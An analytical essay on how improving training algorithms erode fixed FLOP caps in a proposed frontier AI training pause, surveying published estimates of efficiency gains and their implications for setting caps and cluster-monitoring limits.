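# Algorithmic Efficiency and Fixed Compute Caps During an AI Training Pause

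## What a compute cap counts, and why better algorithms weaken it

A compute cap is a legal limit on the amount of arithmetic used to train one AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. A pause on frontier AI training, meaning the training of models at or beyond the best of the day, can take the form of such a cap. Developers may keep using existing models and training small ones, but nobody may start a training run above the limit. A fixed cap weakens over time because researchers find better network designs, data and training methods, each of which lowers the FLOP needed for a given capability. These improvements are together called algorithmic progress, although a newsletter writer at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, suspects that better data accounts for most of it.

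Two models from the Qwen Team, the language-model group at the Chinese company Alibaba, give a sense of the size of the effect. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months apart. Neither is near the frontier today, but the team published the numbers one needs to work out their training totals, which many frontier developers keep to themselves. The usual estimate is

FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

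where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The six comes from how training works. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and then in about four more operations while the computer works out how the parameter should change. Some models, known as mixture-of-experts models, send each token through only a fraction of their parameters, and for these N is the number active on one token.

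The older model has 72 billion parameters, all of them active, and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). Its training compute was therefore about 6 × 72 billion × 18 trillion, or 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The newer model has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token, and it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Its training compute was about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, a twelfth as much.

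A pause that forbade training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would have blocked the older model and allowed the newer one. Here are some of the scores the Qwen Team reports for the finished versions of both. "Thinking" means the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

| | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking off | Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.5 × 10²³ | 6.5 × 10²³ |
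| Under a 10²⁴ cap | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 86.8 | 84.1 | 89.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 49.0 | 54.8 | 65.8 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME'24) | 18.9 | 32.8 | 80.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench v5) | 30.7 | 29.8 | 62.6 |

With thinking on, the smaller model scores higher than the older one on all 23 tests for which the team gives both scores, and with thinking off it does so on 15. The base models, meaning the models before their final rounds of training, are closer still. The older one leads on 10 of 15 tests, but always by less than five points. So a twelfth of the compute was enough to produce a base model nearly as good as the older one, and later training and longer reasoning put the smaller model ahead.

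In its last stage of training, the smaller model also learned to imitate a larger model from the same family, either Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B, a technique called distillation. The same rule puts the training compute of those two models at about 6.9 × 10²⁴ and 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a cap in force throughout would have forbidden both. A developer starting from nothing under the cap might well not have got this far in the same time. But larger models would already exist when a pause began, and anyone could keep distilling from the published ones.

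### What the count includes and what it misses

Training FLOP is the total number of operations used in a training run, though people often confuse it with operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. In a week at that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore take about 5,300 of these chips a week, or about a hundred of them a year. Chips run well below their rated speed in real training, so a real run would need more chips or more time.

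Training FLOP is a useful measure for a pause mainly because a developer can calculate it before the run begins, from the number of parameters and tokens it has chosen. Nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists, and a pause is supposed to prevent dangerous models from existing. Heim and Koessler add that an outside party, such as the company that owns the data centre, can check the figure without seeing the developer's proprietary details. The calculation is easy. The measure is also fairly hard to game, because a developer who uses less compute with the same design and training method gets a weaker model.

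Even so, Heim and Koessler recommend compute thresholds only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. The thresholds they discuss work roughly this way. Passing 10²⁵ FLOP under the EU's AI Act, or 10²⁶ under the 2023 US executive order (since revoked), triggered duties to notify, test and secure, but not a ban. A pause would depend much more on setting the threshold correctly. A misplaced EU threshold means that some company does unnecessary paperwork or escapes scrutiny for a while, whereas a misplaced cap in a pause would ban a harmless model or permit a dangerous one, unless the law also applied some other test.

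The usual count also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text, because fine-tuning typically took about 1% as much compute, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. Yet they cite estimates that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A recital of the EU's AI Act instead suggests also counting fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The EU's broader count looks like the safer choice for a pause, since Heim and Koessler wrote before developers began to train models heavily on reasoning. In the largest Qwen3 model, 170 steps of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) raised the AIME'24 score from 70.1 to 85.1.

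The compute behind a distilled model is harder to count. The Qwen Team compared two ways of finishing an 8-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU hours and brought its AIME'24 score to 67.6, while distillation from a larger model took 1,800 GPU hours and brought it to 74.4. Neither GPU-hour figure includes the compute used to train the larger model. Training totals also leave out the compute a model uses when it answers. The two right-hand columns of the table above describe the same trained parameters, and the mathematics score rises from 32.8 to 80.4 because the model is allowed to write for longer.

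### Effective compute

Suppose a drafter settles all of that and counts every operation correctly. The count still leaves out how well the developer used them. To put a number on this, researchers use an efficiency multiplier: how many times more FLOP an older reference method would need to match the newer one. Effective compute is then

effective compute = efficiency multiplier × training FLOP

If a new method reaches the same capability with a tenth of the FLOP, its multiplier is 10, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP has an effective compute of 10²⁵. A fixed cap on FLOP therefore allows more effective compute each time somebody improves the method.

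Hernandez and Brown, two researchers at OpenAI, introduced the term in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They defined it by asking how much more FLOP it would have taken to match the capabilities of the leading 2018 models by scaling up the models of 2012. Scaling up here means adding compute, along with the parameters and data that go with it, and doing some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that".

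Nobody ever trained those giant 2012 models, so Hernandez and Brown instead measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in deep learning. They trained a series of these networks and counted the FLOP each one used before it first equalled AlexNet's accuracy at labelling photographs. The FLOP needed had fallen 25-fold by 2018 and 44-fold by 2019. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Multiplying 25 by 300,000 gave them a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute, an estimate they labelled as more speculative than the rest of the paper.

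These figures depend heavily on the baseline. Hernandez and Brown compare the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with two earlier systems on the same translation benchmark. Its multiplier is 61 against Seq2Seq and 9 against GNMT, a later and better system. EfficientNet, an image network, has a multiplier of 44 against AlexNet at AlexNet's accuracy, and 10 against the stronger ResNet at ResNet's accuracy.

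The choice of test matters as much. Suppose the reference is the recipe behind Qwen2.5-72B, meaning its design, data and settings. On tests where Qwen3-30B-A3B does better, such as competition mathematics, the older recipe would have needed more than 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match it, so the newer recipe's multiplier is above 12. On the general-knowledge tests where the newer base model trails, the multiplier is below 12. The same pair of models therefore gives several correct values of effective compute, depending on the test.

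The measured efficiency gain can also depend on the size of the training run. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of language network. The Transformer's efficiency advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. A treaty clause that limited "effective compute" to 10²⁵ FLOP without naming a reference recipe or a measure of capability would set no limit.

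### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

On a graph with training FLOP on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis, each training recipe traces a rising curve, and a better recipe's curve lies further to the left. The horizontal gap between two curves, measured at a capability that some model already has, is the reduction in FLOP needed to reach that capability. This reduction is called catch-up progress. The vertical gap, measured at a fixed budget, is the extra capability that the better recipe produces with the same FLOP. It counts as frontier progress when it raises the best capability anyone can attain with that budget.

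Developers catching up to an existing capability have some advantages. They know it is attainable, and they can distill models that already have it or use them to generate training data, while developers at the frontier have no stronger model to copy. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher.

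It would be a mistake to conclude that frontier progress must be slower, though. Hernandez and Brown thought that their 25-fold figure, which is a catch-up figure, probably understated the real gain, because the first system to show a new capability often embodies savings that nobody measures. Scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing system, to the level of AlphaGo at the board game Go could easily, they thought, have taken 1,000 times more compute or worse. I̶t̶ ̶i̶s̶ ̶

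The purpose of the cap determines which of the two a drafter should watch. Suppose governments have found that an existing model can help people build weapons, have withdrawn it, and want nobody to train its equal. The cap then has to keep a known capability out of reach, so the drafter should watch catch-up progress, which is how fast the minimum FLOP needed to reach that capability falls. Distillation counts fully toward catch-up progress for as long as copies or outputs of larger models circulate.

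Whether a cap can prevent capabilities that no model yet has depends on frontier progress, meaning improvement in the best model anyone can train with exactly the permitted compute. A low cap can delay those capabilities. If the strongest existing model took 10²⁶ FLOP and the cap is 10²⁴, training methods must become about 100 times more efficient than those used for that model before a permitted run can overtake it. Until then, developers under the cap are only catching up, and they can learn from stronger models. After that, they have no stronger models to learn from, and the rate of progress may change. A drafter with this aim needs to estimate both how long the delay will last and how fast progress will be afterward.

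### Two harms

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, describes a regime in which states forbid training above a compute cap. They also move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that would undermine the cap, and verify one another's compliance. Smaller clusters stay unmonitored. Barnett sets two conditions for the cap to work: advanced models must need large, monitored clusters to train, and any model developers can train under the cap must not be dangerous. More efficient algorithms can cause both conditions to fail.

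If a dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP with the reference recipe and the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer can legally train a model with that capability in a monitored data centre once the efficiency multiplier reaches 100. The monitoring would measure the compute accurately, but the cap would be too high to prevent the training. States can lower the cap if they notice the problem in time.

Suppose that clusters of up to ten A100s escape monitoring. Ten of these chips running at full rated speed perform about 10²³ FLOP in a year. When the multiplier reaches 1,000, that is enough to train the dangerous model, and lowering the cap achieves little because nobody inspects clusters that small. States would have to find and watch smaller clusters, which means more sites and more intrusive searches. Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer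 graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold per year, with a range of 2 to 50. At the tenfold rate, the multiplier would go from 100 to 1,000 in twelve months.

The gap between the two dates depends on both the cap and the monitoring limit. If clusters of a hundred A100s went unmonitored, a patient developer could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a year by running one cluster at full speed, and both harms would occur at about the same time. Whoever sets the cap should therefore set it together with the monitoring limit.

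Mistakes here are also hard to undo. If a permitted run produces a dangerous model, lowering the cap afterwards does not affect that model. Barnett points out that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a handful, and that nobody yet knows how to verify that every copy has been deleted.

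## Estimating how fast the compute needed for a capability falls

How long a cap keeps a known capability out of reach depends on how fast the least FLOP needed for that capability falls. Published estimates of the yearly fall mostly run from about threefold to sixtyfold, and some individual results are far higher. Researchers state the rate either as a yearly factor or as a halving time, and the two convert by

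yearly factor = 2^(12 ÷ halving time in months)

A halving time of 8.4 months is a fall of 2.7-fold a year. Tenfold a year means a halving every 3.6 months.

Almost all of these estimates rest on records of models that developers trained for their own reasons. Developers improved their methods and increased the size of their training runs at the same time, so an analyst has to work out how much of the improvement came from each.

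### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

The best-known estimate, about threefold a year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected results for more than 400 language models published between 2012 and 2023. For about 231 of these, they had all the data the method needs: publication date, number of parameters N, number of training tokens D, and held-out loss, which is the model's average prediction error on text kept out of its training data. The test text came from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, a collection researchers have used for decades.

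They started from a scaling law, a fitted curve that relates a model's size and data to its loss:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, E is the error that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. More parameters shrink the middle term and more data shrinks the last one. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods work like a bonus of extra parameters and extra data, and that the bonus grows at a steady rate. A model published t years after the reference date counts as if it had N × e^(nt) parameters and D × e^(dt) tokens. The fit finds the values of n and d that best match the records. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the rate n + d, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every

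ln 2 ÷ (n + d) years

The estimated halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a factor of 2.7 per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. Ho and colleagues tried about ninety versions of the formula, and the ten best together gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Epoch AI now reports a factor of 3 per year, calculated on updated data, with an interval of 1.5 to 64.

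The estimate is an older baseline, based on records that stop in 2023. It covers only pre-training, so it leaves out fine-tuning and what developers have since learned about training models to reason. It also relies heavily on extrapolation. The fitted trend implies a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but no pair of models in the records shows a gain of even 10,000-fold.

People who write about pauses still rely on the estimate that the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses it to calculate that a model which needed 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, the model would need 100, and an inspector looking for clusters of 1,000 chips would miss it.

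The fit also assumes that every developer in a given year has equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that methods differ between developers, who choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. If developers with weaker methods compensate by training on more data, the fit underestimates how much extra data helps, attributes the difference to the passage of time, and so overestimates the rate of progress. If the developers with the best methods train on the most data, it underestimates the rate of progress.

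Whitfill simulated this using the dataset sizes and dates in the 2024 records, and set the true improvement in data efficiency at 45% a year. The fitted estimate was 93% a year when better methods tended to be used with less data (a correlation of −0.5) and 16.5% when they tended to be used with more (a correlation of 0.5).

He also roughly estimates the real error. The fit calculates the rate of progress by dividing the yearly improvement in the data term by β, the exponent that describes how much extra data helps. Experiments that hold the algorithms fixed put β near 0.37, while the 2024 fit put it near 0.04, which would make the rate about nine times too high. If the whole estimated growth rate were too high by that factor, the halving time would rise from 8.4 months to more than six years, the yearly factor would fall from about 3 to 1.1, and a fixed cap would hold for decades.

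Whitfill calls this very much a first-pass argument, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, his short introduction to the note, describes it as weak evidence. Direct comparisons between models also make so large a correction hard to believe. Epoch AI points to gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Epoch calculates that the difference amounts to a twofold to fivefold improvement a year. The two Qwen models compared earlier suggest even faster progress, since a twelfth of the compute produced a nearly equal base model within eight months. Pairs like these should hardly exist if the improvement were only 1.1-fold a year, even allowing for selective choice of examples.

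### Using model families to measure what compute buys

Measuring the value of extra compute only among models that share a training recipe can reduce Whitfill's problem. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using a measure of capability broader than loss. They used 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place all the models and benchmarks on a single scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal. The original GPT-4 has a C of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting has a C of 2.65. The C of the best available models rose by about 0.55 a year.

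They then related capability to training FLOP, F:

C = k log F + b

The logarithm is natural. The slope k is the return to compute, and b is the quality of the method. If an old and a new model have the same capability, then

k log F_old + b_old = k log F_new + b_new

and rearranging gives

F_old ÷ F_new = exp((b_new − b_old) ÷ k)

So the compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of exp(Δb ÷ k), where Δb is the rise in b over that year. Among the leading models that were not distilled, b rose by 0.297 a year. The average k was 0.168, so using ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. These values give a yearly fall of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about sixfold.

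To measure k, one needs several models trained in the same way at different sizes, with known compute and enough benchmark scores. Only three families qualified, all of them from Meta, with four models in each. These twelve models determine k, and k determines how much of the progress of every other model counts as better method. This is what each family gives by itself:

| Family used to measure k | k | Rise in b per year | Yearly fall in compute (95% interval) |
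|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7 to 50) |

(The inputs are rounded, so the last column does not follow from them exactly.) A small change in k matters a great deal because k is the divisor inside an exponential and also affects b. If more compute raises capability only a little, then the big training runs of recent years explain little of the improvement, and under the formula, the rest comes from better methods. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

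Another estimate of k, using all models with known compute, was 0.22, with a yearly fall of 2.7-fold to 3.5-fold. That fall is probably too low, because models with more compute also tend to have better methods, and the estimate attributes the gains from both to compute. A regression of capability on compute and release date together gave a fall of 20-fold (95% interval 7 to 40), which implies a k of about 0.12. Most of the gap between the threefold and 20-fold estimates therefore depends on whether k is nearer 0.22 or 0.12. A government that could obtain training compute totals and scores for a few more model families could narrow that gap considerably.

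By the same equation, frontier capability would rise by Δb, or about 0.3 units a year, if compute were held fixed, with a range of roughly 0.1 to 0.5 across the three families. That is a little over half the recent pace at the frontier. All of these figures assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs, which may well be false.

### Following the cheapest model at each score

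The rate of catch-up progress at a given capability level can also be estimated without k. The estimate uses only the models that reached that level with less training compute than every earlier model that reached it. The rate is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of these models' training compute against their release dates.

Ho and colleagues did this as a check on their main result. Their estimates ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year depending on the capability level, with a median of about 10-fold. They considered the method quite unreliable.

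A fuller attempt, from December 2025, covered models released between March 2023 and September 2025. It set a capability threshold at every fifth point of the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks at the time, compiled by the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI lists the median result as a 16-fold fall in compute a year. An average that gave more weight to the better-documented thresholds was almost 60-fold. After considering other evidence, the author estimated 20-fold overall, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

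The estimated yearly fall in compute varies widely between score levels. Of the twelve levels with a usable line, seven gave a fall of between 8-fold and 26-fold a year. The line for a score of 50 gave 2-fold, based on only two models. The line for 25 gave 210-fold, and the line for 45 gave about 30,000-fold. Leaving out the 45 level lowers the weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold, so the median is safer to quote.

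The line for 45 shows how such figures arise. It begins in February 2025 with Grok 3, which xAI trained using an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less compute by the available estimates. Nobody's methods improved that much in a week. The whole line covers less than seven months, so extrapolating it to a year magnifies the error. Ho and colleagues give a clearer example, in which GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Taken at face value, that would be a 5¹²-fold gain per year, or about 244 million-fold.

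Errors in the compute estimates also tend to make the fall look faster. The method keeps only the lowest figure so far at each capability level, so a single underestimate can set the trend line, while an overestimate usually drops out unless it belongs to the first model at that level. An early version of the December analysis gave a fall of about 200-fold a year because the records for two models were wrong. Even with those records corrected, removing a single model from the trend line for a score of 40 can change the estimated fall to anything between 8-fold and 17,000-fold a year.

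In the discussion that followed, a critic argued that two wasteful models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, were driving the results. The author reran the analysis without them. The weighted average fell to 44-fold, the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. He still thought the estimates were too high, because developers tune newer models more closely to benchmarks, test questions leak into training data over time, and reasoning models get part of their score from compute used while answering. But he agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up progress.

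The criticism about reasoning models is fair if the aim is to measure how much the methods have improved, but it matters less for setting a cap on training. The cap fails if a developer can stay under it and still get the forbidden capability by letting the model write for longer, unless the extra writing costs more than the people of concern can afford.

The author also made a testable forecast based on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 29 September 2025. That model scored 65.9 on the index and took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The author predicted that by 29 September 2026 the least compute used to train a model scoring at least 65 would be about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much, with an 80% interval of 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. The critic predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a 13-fold fall, with an interval of 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. Although the two had argued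 at length about method, their forecasts differed by less than a factor of two.

The forecast's date has passed, but today's index alone can't show whether it was right. Artificial Analysis has changed the index's make-up since the forecast, so a score of 65 may not represent the same capability as it did in 2025. One could still test the forecast's underlying claim by running the ten benchmarks of late 2025 on today's small models, or by placing the old model on the new scale and finding the model that matches it with the least training compute. Either test would require a reliable figure for the total compute used to train the matching model.

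### How the answer depends on the capability level

Some of the spread between levels is noise, but there is also a reason to expect different rates at different levels. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, showed this for image recognition. They were examining Hernandez and Brown's comparison with AlexNet, which gives a halving time of about 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the halving time for several levels of accuracy on the same collection of photographs:

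| Accuracy required | Halving time in months | As a yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000× |

AlexNet's accuracy was about 63%, and the best networks of 2021 reached about 87% without extra training data. If the target accuracy is low, an old method can reach it with moderately more compute, so the new method saves only a moderate amount. Reaching a high target might take the old method an impractically large amount of compute or might be impossible, so almost all of the improvement is attributed to the better method. The last row is useless as a forecast, but the trend in the other rows makes sense. Erdil and Besiroglu preferred to fit a formula with a time term, like the one for language models, and estimated a halving time of about nine months (95% interval 4 to 25).

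For language models the pattern is less clear. In the December 2025 analysis, compute requirements fell fastest at scores of 25 and 45, and the three highest levels, which had two models each, were among the slower ones. A drafter should still estimate the rate at the capability level of the model that worries the government, because an average over all levels includes many that weak models passed years ago, where compute requirements may fall more slowly.

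### Working back from prices

The price of using a model provides evidence from outside the training records. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the lowest price on offer for each model between April 2024 and November 2025 and multiplied it by the number of tokens the model used on a benchmark. That gave the cost of running the whole test. For GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science test, they had 138 such prices covering 93 models. They then fitted

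log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × (transformed score) + β₂ × time

where β₂ is the yearly change in the price of a given score. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. For those, the price of a given score fell by 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

Some of that fall comes from competition, which forces sellers to cut their margins, and from cheaper chips, rather than from better methods. Gundlach and colleagues reduced the effect of competition by looking only at open-weight models, which sell for little more than cost because any company can download and host them. They then removed the effect of cheaper chips by dividing by the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about threefold a year. The rate again varies with the level of capability. Among all models, the price of a top-range GPQA-Diamond score fell 31-fold a year, and that of a bottom-range score fell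 1.7-fold.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists the two estimates beside a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. It converts the three figures to halving times of eight, seven and a half, and six months respectively. Their closeness is weaker support for the older baseline than it looks, because they measure different things. The first covers pre-training up to 2023, the second is a price estimate that covers the cost of running a model, and the third is an informed guess.

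The difference between running and training a model matters for a cap. Gundlach and colleagues use a rule of thumb that the compute needed to run a model is proportional to its number of parameters, while the compute needed to train it is proportional to the square of that number, because bigger models also get more data. If the threefold fall in running costs came entirely from smaller models, training compute would have fallen ninefold. In practice the rule often fails. Developers can also cut running costs by training a small model on far more data than the rule assumes, as the Qwen Team did with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which offsets some of the reduction in training compute. Prices therefore show that efficiency is improving quickly, but not how quickly the training FLOP needed for a capability is falling.

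Gundlach and colleagues' results also support part of the critic's claim about reasoning. When they held the cost of running GPQA-Diamond fixed, scores improved at about half the usual rate, so much of the apparent progress on that test coincided with higher spending per answer. The effect was considerably smaller for competition mathematics and programming.

### Missing compute figures and tuned benchmarks

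Epoch AI thinks the intervals are wide mainly because good data is scarce. Many developers do not publish their training compute, and leaving their models out can bias the result in either direction. For example, one line starts with Grok 3, but OpenAI's o1 reached that capability level earlier and may well have used less compute. If it did, including it would make the line start lower and fall more gently. But if the missing models include the most efficient ones released later, the true line falls faster than the one based on known models.

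Post-training is the largest gap in these estimates because most compute records count only pre-training. That used to make little difference, but some newer models get a great deal of reinforcement learning, so their recorded totals understate the compute used to train them. A cap that counts all training FLOP would therefore become less restrictive somewhat more slowly than the records imply. There is little evidence on how fast post-training efficiency improves. Epoch AI lists a figure from Anthropic of threefold a year, which the company calls informal and gives no reasoning for, and an estimate that early reasoning models brought a gain of roughly tenfold on science and mathematics tests. Multiplying Anthropic's figure by the older threefold estimate for pre-training gives ninefold a year, but the evidence is too weak to rely on that number.

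Tuning to benchmarks is easier to examine. If developers train their models to do well on popular tests, scores rise faster than general ability and the estimated fall in compute is too large. Ho and colleagues compared capability estimates from benchmarks that leading developers advertise with estimates from benchmarks they do not. The advertised benchmarks gave estimates 0.12 units higher on average, equivalent to two to three months of progress at the frontier, but a random split of the benchmarks could easily have produced a gap that size.

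Even so, with k at 0.168, 0.12 units corresponds to a factor of two in compute. If all of that tuning had happened in a single year, a true threefold fall would have looked like a sixfold one. The yearly rate would hardly change if the tuning had built up over several years or had been there all along. Whether a developer advertises a benchmark is also a crude sign of tuning, since a model trained on one mathematics test will tend to improve on others. Epoch AI takes benchmark tuning as a reason to be slightly more sceptical of fast progress, which seems about right.

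### A range for setting the cap

Epoch AI's guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, covers all training compute, including post-training. For a drafter who wants to keep an existing capability out of reach, a defensible working range is threefold to twentyfold a year, with tenfold in the middle. The low end is the pre-training baseline, and a much lower figure is hard to justify without accepting Whitfill's correction in full. The high end is slightly above the median of the December 2025 analysis and matches its author's overall view. Higher averages depend heavily on one or two levels of one index. The working range is narrower than the published 80% intervals, and the true rate could fall outside it.

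In the earlier example, the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP and a dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ with present methods. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a permitted run can reach that capability after 4.2 years. At tenfold it takes 2 years, at twentyfold 1.5, and at fiftyfold about 1.2. The choice between threefold and tenfold changes the answer by more than two years, compared with about four months for the choice between twentyfold and fiftyfold. If a drafter adopts the familiar threefold figure and the requirement falls faster than that, the mistake would be discovered only after a dangerous model had been trained. The cap should therefore be safe at tenfold at least, and preferably at twentyfold, with threefold used only to estimate how long the restrictions might last if things go well.

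## Judging whether efficiency would keep rising during a pause

The yearly rates in the last section come from a period when developers kept training larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that compute in the largest runs grew about 4.2-fold a year. A pause would end that growth. If better methods depend on it, the compute needed for a given capability will fall more slowly during a pause, and a cap designed for a tenfold yearly fall will be stricter than necessary. If they don't, a cap that assumes a slowdown will be too high.

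### Gains that grow with the size of the run

The main evidence for a slowdown comes from experiments in which Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs of increasing size on the same web text. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer lets each token draw directly on every token before it. These experiments produced the multipliers mentioned earlier, 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. Researchers call a gain like this, which grows with the size of the run, scale-dependent.

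For each design, they fitted the curve

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute, 1.9 is their estimate of the error that no model can remove, and A and α are constants. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so extra compute lowers the Transformer's loss faster. Setting the two losses equal shows that the Transformer's multiplier grows in proportion to

C^(0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1) = C^0.39

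where C is now the Transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in the size of the run makes the multiplier about 2.4 times larger.

The other big scale-dependent gain came from a change in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending extra compute mostly on parameters. With ten times the compute, their rule makes the model 5.4 times larger and the dataset only 1.9 times larger. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow about equally, or roughly 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. Their rule is named after Chinchilla, the model they trained with it. Within the range Kaplan's team tested, the two rules perform about equally well, but the older one wastes more and more compute as runs get bigger.

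Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the improvements they consider give a combined 21,400-fold efficiency gain over the LSTM when extrapolated to about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the size they take as the frontier in 2025. The switch to the Transformer accounts for 846-fold, the Chinchilla rule for nearly tenfold, and everything else for less than threefold. For 2012 to 2023, they estimate a 6,930-fold gain, compared with the 22,000-fold gain underlying the familiar threefold-a-year estimate. The latest revision of the paper lowers their estimate for 2012 to 2023 to about 3,360-fold.

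The smaller improvements overlap a good deal. When the team removed four later refinements from a modern Transformer one at a time, the efficiency losses multiplied to 3.43-fold, but removing all four together reduced efficiency only 1.33-fold. An old component probably fits badly into a modern design, so swapping one back in alone makes the new component look more valuable than it is.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 analysis by a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses the paper's figures to estimate how fast methods improved with the size of the run held fixed. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain from 2017 to 2025 is 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, or 1.9-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the single switch from the LSTM to the Transformer. The four refinements, together with the twofold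 gain that Gundlach and colleagues allow for mixture-of-experts designs, come to about 2.7-fold in eight years, or 13% a year.

During a pause, developers would keep using Transformers, but the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would stop growing because permitted runs would stop growing. Forethought concludes that a fixed cap would hold up better than the threefold estimate implies. It also expects researchers to struggle more to find new scale-dependent methods under a cap. If a method gives a small gain in a permitted run and a large one in a forbidden run, researchers may never see it beat a carefully tuned older method.

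A related danger is that a method found during the pause could raise efficiency threefold under the cap and a hundredfold in a much larger run. An illegal run above the cap, or the first legal run after the pause, could then produce a stronger model than the same run would have produced when the pause began.

### How much of the recent rate this explains

The step from 26-fold to more than 20,000-fold extrapolates over more than five orders of magnitude, from LSTM runs below 10¹⁷ FLOP to runs of about 10²³. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this heroic and adds that the scale-dependence might itself change with scale. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. Their total for 2023, originally 3,360-fold, then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. They also admit that nobody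 has studied the scaling of LSTMs as thoroughly as that of Transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap.

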